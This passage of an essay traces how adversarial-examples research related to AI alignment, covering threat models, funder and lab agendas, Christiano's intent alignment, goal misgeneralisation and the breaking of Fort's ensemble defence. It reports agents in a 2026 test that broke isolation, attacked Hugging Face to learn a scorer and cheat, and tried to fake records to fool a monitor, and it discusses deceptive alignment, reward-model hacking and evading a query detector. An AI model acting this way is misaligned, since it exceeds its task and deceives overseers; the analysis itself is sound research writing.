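Catherine Olsson, who had helped design the unrestricted adversarial examples contest, similarly distinguished in 2019 between an unsolved research problem and a real-world threat model. Nobody knows how to build a classifier that always ignores changes a person would ignore, and this problem can be worth studying even if no criminal would ever exploit the weakness. A threat model needs someone with a reason to attack and no easier way to do it.

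Olsson drew on Abram Demski's distinction between research as an intellectual puzzle and research as an instrumental strategy. Demski worked on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and act. She thought researchers in that field had run into similar confusion when justifying its importance. She left open which kinds of work on adversarial examples would produce lasting insights and which were dead ends.

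Olsson believed machine learning experts usually understood the difference, while people in the media and policy often missed it. If so, the experts did not always make the difference clear in their papers. Gilmer and colleagues quote one paper that calls small perturbations a "major security concern in real-world applications" of neural networks.

### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known companies. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool it.

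The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Phishers have used these methods for decades, and none requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues admit they cannot be certain how phishers made any particular page. Their sample also leaves out pages the detector confidently accepted as harmless, which would include the most successful attacks.

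A search of a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning." This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because victims may not notice or report them.

Real systems are also harder to probe than the models in most papers. At Facebook, the classifier that checks the content of a post is the last of four layers of defence. The earlier ones look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, so they have difficulty learning from repeated attempts.

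Attackers and defenders also have to choose where to put their effort. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past detectors. In a 2021 competition to disguise phishing pages, the winning team gave up its plan to copy the detectors and attack the copies because the ranking penalised queries. It relied on its knowledge of web pages instead.

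Two of the researchers behind the stop sign stickers also later criticised the field. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) discuss four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Security researchers carried out three of them. In the fourth, from 2018, two fraudsters used photographs and a deepfake app to get past face recognition in China's tax system, and their shell company issued fake invoices. They used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed the fake images straight into the software. They were real attackers, and their images were adversarial examples in the broad sense, but Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues describe their method as closer to brute force.

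The same paper argues that defenders should watch for attackers as well as improve the model, because most attacks need many similar queries. A projected gradient descent attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model eventually succeeded in all 100 trials without monitoring, and in only 7 with a detector called Blacklight. Attackers could almost always evade the detector by sending more than 35 unrelated images between attempts, but this slowed the attack and they had to guess how long the detector's memory was.

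### What this meant for the safety argument

The lack of a realistic attacker weakened one reason for calling this work safety research. The 2017 competition organisers worried about attacks on more powerful AI systems, but that worry is justified only if an attacker would choose this method over easier ones.

Goodfellow's argument about learned components still holds, because an agent can fool its own reward model without a human attacker. Gilmer and colleagues themselves describe adversarial robustness as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. They criticised papers that claimed to improve security, so their criticism is not evidence that they had given up on the safety case for studying adversarial examples.

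But the agent, like the spammer, has no reason to limit itself to small changes. It may also find something easier than fooling the reward model. The cleaning robot that disables its own vision is like the vandal who knocks over the stop sign, and a more robust classifier would stop neither of them. So the safety argument, too, gave little support to the benchmark that most defence papers used. The case for treating work on that benchmark as safety research rested mainly on the hope that its lessons would carry over to harder problems.

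## How far did the work lose its place among safety priorities?

Adversarial robustness stayed on prominent safety agendas between 2017 and 2026, and the number of papers about it grew. But the problem that most defence papers had studied, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image, lost its place among safety priorities. It is much less clear whether fewer alignment researchers worked on robustness, because lists of priorities and counts of papers don't show who was working on what.

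More papers on a topic also don't mean it has become a higher priority. If researchers published 900 papers on robustness and 100 on misalignment in one year, and 1,800 and 600 a few years later, the number of robustness papers would double, but their share of the total would fall from 90% to 75%.

### DeepMind separates robustness from reward hacking

The 2016 agenda had discussed adversarial examples under reward hacking. A year later, researchers at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, put attacks and reward hacking into different categories. Their paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), presented simple tests for eight safety problems. In each test, an agent earns reward as it moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it does what the researchers really wanted. They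 called a problem one of robustness if the reward and the hidden score were the same, and one of specification if the two differed.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" classed resisting adversaries as a robustness problem, along with coping with unfamiliar surroundings. It classed reward hacking, which it called "reward gaming", as a specification problem, meaning that the reward doesn't match what the designers want. By this definition, Goodfellow's agent that fools its own reward model also has a specification problem. The case that had linked adversarial examples most closely to alignment therefore fell outside robustness.

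In the test for adversaries, the agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In one version, a "foe" uses the agent's past choices to guess which box the agent will open next and puts the reward in the other. An agent that always opens the left box soon stops finding the reward, while one that chooses at random finds it about half the time. This test did not involve altered images either, but Leike and colleagues cite adversarial examples, including Huang and colleagues' attacks on game-playing agents, as a related line of research.

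In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers published a scheme that made robustness one of the three main parts of technical safety. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) summarises the scheme as follows: specification defines a system's purpose, robustness lets the system withstand disturbances, and assurance covers monitoring and controlling it in operation. 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, by explaining that he didn't consider robustness a side project, just as a bridge designer wouldn't consider keeping the bridge up to be one. But he was talking about reliability in general, which includes much more than resisting attacks.

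CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the same three categories to explain AI safety to policy readers. In 2021, four years after OpenAI's post, it still counted work on adversarial examples as safety research, and published a brief on them in a series on key concepts in AI safety. Other briefs in the series covered topics such as interpretability and specification. The brief on adversarial examples called them "a particularly challenging type of input" and described a safety approach to preventing the failures they cause.

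### A main heading in 2021

Robustness was the first of four main headings in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an agenda by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021). The others were monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which means using machine learning to protect AI systems from outside risks such as cyberattacks. Two of the paper's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 agenda. Resistance to attack was now one of two parts of the robustness section. The other covered rare and extreme events, such as the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes.

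Robustness ranked higher than it had in 2016, but robustness and alignment now had separate headings. Hendrycks and colleagues defined alignment as building models that represent human values and optimise them safely. They described adversarial robustness mainly as protection against people who deceive a model, for example to get malware past a detector.

Most work was still on norm-bounded perturbations, and they also warned against concentrating too much on any one simplified problem. They suggested studying visible changes, attacks that the defender has not seen before, and attackers who can send only a limited number of queries. Defences could also use features of real systems that most benchmarks leave out. A self-driving car has several cameras, for instance, so it could check whether an altered sign looks the same in all of them.

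Hendrycks and colleagues thought a system that can withstand the worst an attacker can do might also cope better with rare accidents. That idea resembles the earlier hope for work on small perturbations, but they proposed only to investigate it.

### What funders and laboratories asked for in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 adversarial work was near the top of at least one major funder's list. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million for technical research over five months. It listed 21 research areas in five groups and marked the areas the funder was most eager to support:

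| Group | Research areas | Marked as favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 |

So half of the favourites were in the adversarial group. Open Philanthropy cautioned that the list leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew well and was not an objective ranking.

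The group's name also covers much more than adversarial examples. Its areas include control evaluations, which test whether AI systems could sabotage their developers if they tried, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that researchers plant in a model to see whether safety training removes them. Both involve attackers and defenders, as adversarial examples do, but the attacker may be the AI system itself.

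Even the area closest to the older work, on jailbreaks, had rules that would exclude most of it. The guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), asked for inputs that make a language model competently pursue a goal its developers tried to forbid. Inputs that only cause a mistake or misunderstanding did not qualify, because the funder expected such failures to become rarer as models became more capable. A network labelling a panda as a gibbon is a mistake of this kind. The funder also preferred inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident to deliberate attacks, saying it was more interested in safety than in security. In 2017, OpenAI had presented adversarial examples as both a safety problem and a security problem.

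Google DeepMind, formed when Google Brain and DeepMind merged in 2023, drew a similar line in its 2025 plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divided the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does something its developer did not intend.
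- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It includes resistance to jailbreaks under misuse and adversarial training under misalignment. Adversarial training here means finding inputs on which a model would behave badly and training the model on them. Shah and colleagues left out the risk of mistakes because they thought ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, could greatly reduce it when there is no adversary.

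The stop sign with stickers on it doesn't fit Shah and colleagues' plan, because the person who put the stickers there is not a user giving the car instructions, and the car does not know it is doing harm. The resulting crash would not count as severe harm either, since they exclude crashes of self-driving cars on the grounds that human drivers regularly cause fatal ones. The plan still covers robustness in the broader sense, and Shah and colleagues wrote that they put significantly more emphasis on robust training than Anthropic had in its earlier discussion.

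Anthropic has since given adversarial robustness its own heading in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, alongside subjects such as scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. The adversaries it describes are users who jailbreak chatbots, and advanced AI systems that try to get past weaker AI monitors. Anthropic asked for tests of whether a jailbreak produces help that someone could really use to do harm, and for defences that adapt to attackers after a model's release. It called the list a "tasting menu", so the order of the headings doesn't indicate their importance. However, Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Robustness* places its robustness team within its alignment science team.

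Two international reviews from 2026 also treat the problem as important and unsolved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers use adversarial training on almost all of the most advanced models but make little use of interpretability methods in production. It also reports slow progress on how models behave in the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026, has a separate section on adversarial robustness. It calls adversarial training a "standard but flawed" defence and cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems, though it credits developers with making attacks on their leading models much harder.

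Nearly every developer uses adversarial training, so it is hardly marginal, but wide use doesn't make it a research priority. Companies may use it because they need to stop jailbreaks before they can sell a product, whatever alignment researchers think of it.

### Counting papers

Publication counts show growth in adversarial robustness research, but they depend heavily on which topics researchers include in AI safety. Juric and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019 on eleven areas of AI ethics, policy and technical safety. They found strong growth in adversarial robustness, though interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Reward hacking received much less attention.

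This growth provides little evidence of what alignment researchers were doing. Juric and colleagues attributed it mainly to near-term applications, for example in transport and medicine. The journals with the most technical safety papers were general ones, led by *Expert Systems with Applications* with 249. Juric and colleagues also noted that much interesting safety work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, had decided not to publish most of its research. Juric and colleagues considered value alignment the most important long-term topic, although it had far fewer papers.

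Adversarial attacks ranked lower in a later review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which sorted 383 papers by the type of risk each addressed. Adversarial attacks came sixth out of eight types, while noisy data and unusual data points came first. To find the papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases in November 2023 for work on AI or machine learning that also contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers cited by or connected with 11 influential works, then read and filtered the results.

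Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms tend to appear together in the titles and abstracts of the same 383 papers, and found four clusters. One was adversarial attacks and defences, so the subject was distinct enough to have its own vocabulary even though most types of risk had more papers.

The ranking is also poor evidence that researchers had neglected attacks in favour of misalignment, because alignment topics appear both above and below adversarial attacks. "Lack of control enforcement", a more common type of risk than adversarial attacks, included agents whose goals conflict with human preferences. The least common type, "undesirable behaviour", included agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, both central concerns in alignment.

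The selection of papers could have changed the result in either direction. Searching for "robust" brings in many papers by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then removed papers that did not clearly state a need for safe AI, which may have excluded many technical papers on image attacks. They also left out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers share much of their work. Their definition of the field suits their aim of showing that AI safety is broader than existential risk, but it is less suited to finding out what alignment researchers cared about.

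Carlini's figure of more than 9,000 papers in ten years is too broad to show the work's place among safety priorities. It covers a whole research field, and most of those papers may have had no connection with alignment.

### People and money

Some of the best-known people in the early work moved to other subjects. Brown was first author on OpenAI's 2020 paper about the language model GPT-3. Olsson went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, where she was first author on a 2022 paper about how language models learn from examples in their input. Goodfellow left Google for Apple in 2019.

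Others stayed with the subject. Carlini kept breaking defences while at Google and moved to Anthropic in 2025. Steinhardt, at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on OpenAI's 2019 test for unforeseen attacks and the 2021 agenda. Chongli Qin, a DeepMind researcher who co-submitted the entry with the perfect score in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, presented her work on reliable machine learning to an effective altruism audience.

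These careers show that some prominent people left the subject, but not why, and they leave out people who joined later. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 15 people, introduced only as "some names", under safeguards that detect and block jailbreaks and similar attacks. Such a list can show that safety researchers were working on attacks in 2025, but not whether they were a larger or smaller share of the field than in 2018, when there were far fewer safety researchers.

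The evidence about funding is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy's grant to Stanford shows that a safety funder was willing to support academic work on adversarial robustness. The funder's $40 million call in 2025 covered 21 research areas, so the total does not show how much went to adversarial work. Neither the grant nor the call establishes whether robustness received a growing or shrinking share of safety funding.

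## Why did alignment researchers come to treat it as a separate problem?

Five arguments support treating adversarial examples separately from misalignment. They come mostly from definitions, interviews and research agendas, which show how people divided up the field but are weaker evidence of why any particular researcher changed topics.

### Mistakes and motives

Paul Christiano drew the clearest dividing line in April 2018, when he was at OpenAI and published a deliberately narrow definition of alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it "is trying to do" what the operator wants. This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. Learning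 about the oranges would make it a better assistant, but no more aligned.

By this definition, a network that labels a panda a gibbon has a problem with its ability. Christiano doesn't mention adversarial examples in the post, so this is an inference, but a straightforward one. He says he preferred the narrow definition because a broader one would include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques.

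To illustrate the distinction, suppose someone asks their household robot to clear the rubbish off the kitchen table, where a passport is lying among some old envelopes. Someone has put a patterned sticker on the passport, so the robot's vision system labels it junk mail with 99% confidence, and the robot throws it away. When the owner explains the mistake, the robot takes the passport out of the bin, because it was only trying to remove rubbish.

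A second robot has excellent vision and recognises the passport, but throws it away too. Its engineers rewarded it for leaving as much of the table bare as possible, and that is now its goal. The owner's explanation changes nothing, since the robot had already recognised the passport. Better vision would not save the passport, and might help the robot find other things to throw away.

A third robot is harder to classify. It learned its aims from a neural network that predicts which rooms its owner would call tidy, but the network gives far too high a score to rooms with a certain pattern on the walls. The robot therefore covers the walls with that pattern. It may be trying to please its owner and be mistaken about how to do so, or it may simply want patterned walls.

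Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, raised this difficulty in a discussion of Christiano's post. Her example was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want from their behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are bad enough, it may infer an entirely wrong goal. She asked where to draw the line between misunderstanding what the user wants and pursuing something unrelated. Christiano had already conceded that his definition was "extremely imprecise" and that it was unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system.

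This is the best reply to the first argument, because the third robot is the case Goodfellow had described in 2017, an agent that fools its own reward model. The definition separates adversarial examples from misalignment when the fooled network is used only for perception, but not cleanly when that network determines the system's goals.

Wei Dai objected that the definition also implied a ranking, because it put some problems he considered crucial and urgent under "competence", where they would look less important. Rohin Shah, who defended the split between motivation and competence, thought disaster was more likely to come from a system that pursued something other than what humans want. That is a judgement about which risks are larger, which can't be settled with a definition.

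Christiano did not treat the distinction as a reason to ignore adversarial examples. He co-authored the paper behind the bird-or-bicycle contest five months after publishing the definition. In December 2021 he gave essentially the same definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), under the more specific name "intent alignment".

### Danger without an attacker

An adversarial example, such as stickers on a stop sign, needs someone to design it. A system with the wrong aims would be just as dangerous if there were no attackers. In the AXRP interview, Christiano's stereotypical bad case was an AI system that wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run and works at cross purposes to humanity. He didn't contrast it with adversarial examples there, but nobody has tampered with this system's inputs, so protecting it from outsiders would not be enough.

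A recent incident fits the argument. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began exchanging messages, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

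Neither METR's nor OpenAI's account of the attack involves an outside attacker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The agents also hadn't mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test, so the incident was unlike an image classifier misreading a stop sign.

The case is weaker evidence of how often systems would behave this way elsewhere, because OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards on a test that asked them to break into software. Training had also reinforced earlier attempts to cheat. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

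The case also does not show that robustness is a separate problem. The agents believed that a model would read the records of their actions and disqualify them if they had cheated, so they looked for ways to fake those records. They were in effect attackers trying to fool a classifier, although OpenAI had not set up that check. OpenAI also found that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents, which left them open to manipulation.

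The general reply to the second argument is that a system can reach harmful inputs without an outside attacker, because strong optimisation can find them too. Goodfellow had argued this about reward-maximizing agents, and Dai extended the idea to people. He suggested that human values may also have something like adversarial examples, and that an AI system sincerely trying to help could stumble on them. It might offer people options that are very hard to resist, like a much stronger version of video game addiction, or persuade them with philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing.

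### Staying competent with the wrong goal

In Huang and colleagues' experiment with Pong, a small change to the screen made the agent miss the ball. The agent still had the same goal but could no longer achieve it. Many alignment researchers worry more about a system that stays capable in a new situation but uses its abilities for the wrong purpose.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in 2019 in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Training selects a system for doing well on the training objective, but the system may end up with a different objective that happened to produce the same behaviour. In one of their examples, designers want a cleaning robot to reduce the dust in a room, but it learns the objective of getting more dust into its vacuum cleaner. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary room. If the robot discovers that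 a potted plant is a richer source of dirt, however, it vacuums up the soil.

Later work called this goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent was still good at jumping over obstacles, so an observer who measured only that skill would have found nothing wrong.

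The difference affects how much harm a failure can do. A confused agent tends to fail at whatever it attempts, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can carry out a long plan and work around attempts to stop it. Keeping the agent's perception reliable would not prevent this, and could make it better at pursuing that goal.

One of two good replies is that the remedies overlap. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. Adversarial training uses the same approach.

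The other reply comes from the work of Ilyas and colleagues on faint but predictive patterns in photographs. If they are right, a network that labels an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon has learned patterns that predicted the labels in training, and it still detects them competently when an attacker changes them. As with the agent that learned to reach the end of the level, two rules gave the same results on the training data, and the system learned one that its designers didn't intend.

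The comparison doesn't extend to deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues also warned about. In deceptive alignment, a system understands that it is in training and behaves well so that its trainers won't change its objective. An ordinary image classifier has no comparable reason to perform better when researchers are testing it. If they find an image it gets wrong, they can add it to the training set, but a deceptive system trained on its failures might learn only to recognise that kind of test.

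### A crowded field

Even researchers who thought robustness mattered for alignment could decide to leave it to others. Effective altruists, who have funded and staffed much of AI safety, often compare problems by how important, tractable, and neglected they are.

A simple model shows why neglect can dominate the comparison. Suppose that every doubling of the number of researchers produces the same amount of progress. The value of adding one more is then roughly proportional to:

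I / n

- I is the importance of the problem.
- n is the number of researchers already working on it.

As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people study adversarial examples and 10 study deceptive alignment, the next researcher adds 100 times as much progress on deceptive alignment. Adversarial examples would have to be 100 times as important to make up for that, so a researcher could leave the subject and still think it relevant.

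In 2020, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, applied similar reasoning to a related area, robustness to unfamiliar conditions. He scored research areas on how much they would help prevent human extinction and how neglected they were, and described the scores as entirely subjective. He gave robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He scored its neglect at 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and expected it to fall to 1 by 2030. Agent foundations got only 3 out of 10 for helpfulness, but 8 for neglect in 2020.

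Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* discussed which safety problems industry will solve without outside help. For example, a company that sells self-driving cars has to make them work in snow, whether or not anyone there worries about human extinction. Shah interpreted Critch as thinking that such incentives were strong enough that people mostly didn't need to worry about robustness, and that governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed with this assessment of the relative risks.

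Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made a related point about adversarial robustness itself in 2022. They called it well known in the wider machine learning community, unlike "extremely neglected" areas such as making AI systems averse to gaining power. But they kept it on their list of research areas relevant to existential risk, so they were arguing for attention to other problems as well, not for dropping adversarial robustness.

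FAR AI responded to this argument in 2023. It accepted that adversarial robustness had received a lot of attention, but noted that progress had been modest and argued that most alignment schemes depend on robust helper models. If an alignment plan can't work without robust components, past work on robustness offers little reassurance when it has failed to produce them.

Most adversarial examples researchers were also working on small changes to images. A safety researcher who joined the field in 2018 to study learned reward models would have had far fewer peers working on the same problem. Commercial incentives are similarly uneven. A company loses customers if its product often fails in public, but it has less reason to prevent failures that are rare or that customers would never notice.

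Hendrycks had another reason to work on topics that attract many academics. He explained in Shah's Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had left the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) out of their 2021 agenda to avoid alienating readers. They had also only hinted at existential risks. He thought research presented as relevant only to AGI would not scale, because most academics would refuse to work on it. The agenda's emphasis on ordinary attackers is therefore poor evidence that he and his co-authors saw no connection between robustness and more extreme risks.

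### The wrong kind of failure

The fifth argument came from Goodfellow himself, who told alignment researchers in December 2017 that small perturbations under the maximum norm were not the real problem.

The failures that alignment researchers fear look very different from one wrong label on a barely altered photograph. An agent may face a situation unlike anything in its training data. It takes many actions, each affecting the next situation, and the harm may be obvious to anyone watching. A model could score perfectly on a benchmark of such photographs and still fail in all of these ways.

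This criticism of the benchmark is hard to dispute. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier had already resisted the changes it trained on and failed completely on others. But a simplified problem can be useful without looking like the real one. Geneticists learn about human heredity from fruit flies because the relevant mechanism is similar. The best reply is therefore to name a mechanism that small image changes share with misalignment. The machine learning researcher Stanislav Fort tried to do that in 2024.

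### Fort's case for studying images

Fort called adversarial attacks a "baby version" of alignment in the title of a lecture that November. He argued that people can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so engineers have to convey this ability to a machine indirectly, by showing it labelled pictures. Human values pose a similar problem, because people also use them without being able to state them in full.

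Training an image classifier seems to work very well. Its labels match people's labels on the training images, new images and images with random noise. The remaining errors are too rare to find by chance, but there are enormous numbers of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible settings, which gives about 10^7398 possible images. If a classifier were wrong on only one in 10^100 of these, it would still be wrong on about 10^7298.

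Fort concluded that a test on a fixed set of examples can show only that a machine agrees with people on average. Researchers have to search for exceptions to learn whether it agrees with them everywhere. He expected more general AI systems to have similar hidden exceptions, and he was sceptical of removing them one at a time. He thought adversarial training takes that approach for images and chatbot guardrails take it for behaviour, with even worse results.

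Fort also thought that the image problem was probably much easier than alignment and that it had good benchmarks, so it would be a good place to develop methods. In his view, people would have to solve it on the way to alignment anyway. This goes further than OpenAI's 2017 suggestion that adversarial examples were a useful problem to practise on, because Fort claimed that the two problems had the same structure.

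The strongest objection is that alignment may not require agreement in every case. In a later talk on his definition, Christiano said that avoiding the worst outcomes requires only a minimal understanding of what people want, such as that they don't want to be killed or lose everything they own. A system could meet that standard and still be wrong about countless unusual cases. On image benchmarks, by contrast, every misclassified picture counts as a failure.

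This objection is weaker the harder the system searches. If a system has a rough but adequate concept of harm and takes ordinary actions, it may never reach the exceptions. But one that searches through billions of plans for the highest score may find a plan that kills people but that its concept of harm doesn't cover. Fort's analogy therefore fits systems that optimise hard against something they have learned much better than it fits systems in general.

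It also leaves out motives. Fort compared the hidden disagreements between people and classifiers to deceptive alignment, but fixed tests miss a classifier's errors only because they don't include them, whereas a deceptive system would choose when to misbehave. Methods for finding a classifier's errors might help find such a system, but they would also have to work when it was trying to avoid detection.

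### How his defence fared

Fort backed his argument with a defence that he hoped would avoid the usual reliance on adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined three ideas:

- **Several resolutions at once:** the network receives copies of each image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise and small shifts. The inspiration was the human eye, which makes small, rapid movements and sees most of a scene slightly blurred.
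- **Answers from inside the network:** classifiers attached to intermediate layers give their own answers. When an attack makes the final layer see a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still mostly see a dog.
- **A cautious way of combining answers:** a rule called CrossMax first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. For each class, it then uses a high-ranking score, such as the third highest, instead of the average.

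Because of the last step, an attacker has to fool several layers to change the result. As a simplified example, suppose ten layers each give "car" a score of 1, and an attacker raises one of these to 100. The average jumps from 1 to 10.9, but the third-highest score is still 1.

Without adversarial training, the defence classified about 72% of attacked images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The attacks used AutoAttack, with the usual limit of 8 out of 255 on the change to each pixel value. Some adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best published results by about 5 and 9 percentage points. Attacks on the model also tended to produce changes that a person could interpret. For example, an attack towards "cat" produced something like a cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that models with this property would generally be robust.

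Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that much of the defense's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The random noise and the CrossMax rule made the model's loss so uneven that attacks got stuck. In one check, they modified the model so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack used in the original test found one for only 60% of the images.

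They then attacked a version of the model that averaged the layers' answers, which gave them a more useful gradient, and tried the resulting images on the real model. Averaging the gradient over many random versions of the input and running the attack for longer reduced accuracy further:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
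| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With CrossMax replaced while calculating the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues used the public training code because the larger and adversarially trained models behind the highest claims were not available, so their results don't show how the 78% and 51% versions would have done. Interpretable changes don't guarantee robustness, since the model they tested produced many such changes and still failed.

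The evaluation also had an error. In the first version, which reported accuracy close to zero, the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could change pixels by up to 8 steps from the previous round's image instead of from the original. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that changes reached about 31 steps after four rounds and could reach 160. Fort found the error in December 2024, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it and published the corrected figures above. Fort's own preliminary test, with a stronger version of the model, gave an accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which is better than 13.6% but less than half of the original claim.

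Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as model failures. At his lecture he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of possible labels. Most people chose the same wrong labels as the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Two pictures and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their attacks had produced interpretable changes.

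The failure of the defence doesn't refute Fort's argument for studying the problem. It illustrates part of that argument, because AutoAttack's fixed attacks missed weaknesses that an active search found. Fort kept connecting the two problems, most recently in his 2026 paper with Salvatore and Ganguli, whose title refers to "exponential misalignment".

The result counts more against his hope that people could make progress on image robustness relatively quickly, because Zhang and colleagues broke the defence by carefully applying existing techniques. Images are a useful testing ground because researchers can settle such disputes clearly. Fort could show that the first evaluation was wrong by measuring how much the pixel values had changed, but nobody has a comparable way to measure what an AI system is trying to do.

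## Which of its ideas did alignment research keep?

Alignment researchers kept the concern with worst-case behaviour, and they kept adversarial training as one way to improve it. In February 2018, Christiano listed ways to improve worst-case performance. His examples of adversarial training included Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper, and his examples of verification included work on certified defences against adversarial examples. Alignment researchers dropped the limit on how far an attacker may change an input, along with most of the image benchmarks.

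### Christiano's three approaches

Christiano was worried about a powerful system that does well on average but fails catastrophically on a few inputs. He called a failure "benign" if the system meets something new and performs badly, even if an attacker benefits, and "malign" if the system stays competent but works towards an unintended goal. He thought only malign failures had to be ruled out in the worst case. The mislabelled panda is benign by this standard, so most of the literature on adversarial images was about failures he was willing to tolerate.

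Christiano's first approach was adversarial training, in which a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs that would cause a catastrophe. But some failures may take the adversary too long to find. He imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 25th would take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years. Either failure could still happen by chance in the outside world.

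Verification means proving that no input makes the system behave badly. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and they first require a definition of "badly." Image researchers could rely on the norm limit for this, but nobody has a comparable formula for catastrophe. Christiano suggested several partial answers, including using a slow but trusted model of the human overseer as the specification.

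The third approach, transparency, is to look inside the model for signs of how it might fail. Christiano was hopeful about this because training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A competent, malign failure therefore has to come from parts of the network that are already active in training, where researchers could in principle find them. But he warned against routinely training away whatever transparency tools reveal, since this might remove only the failures people can understand.

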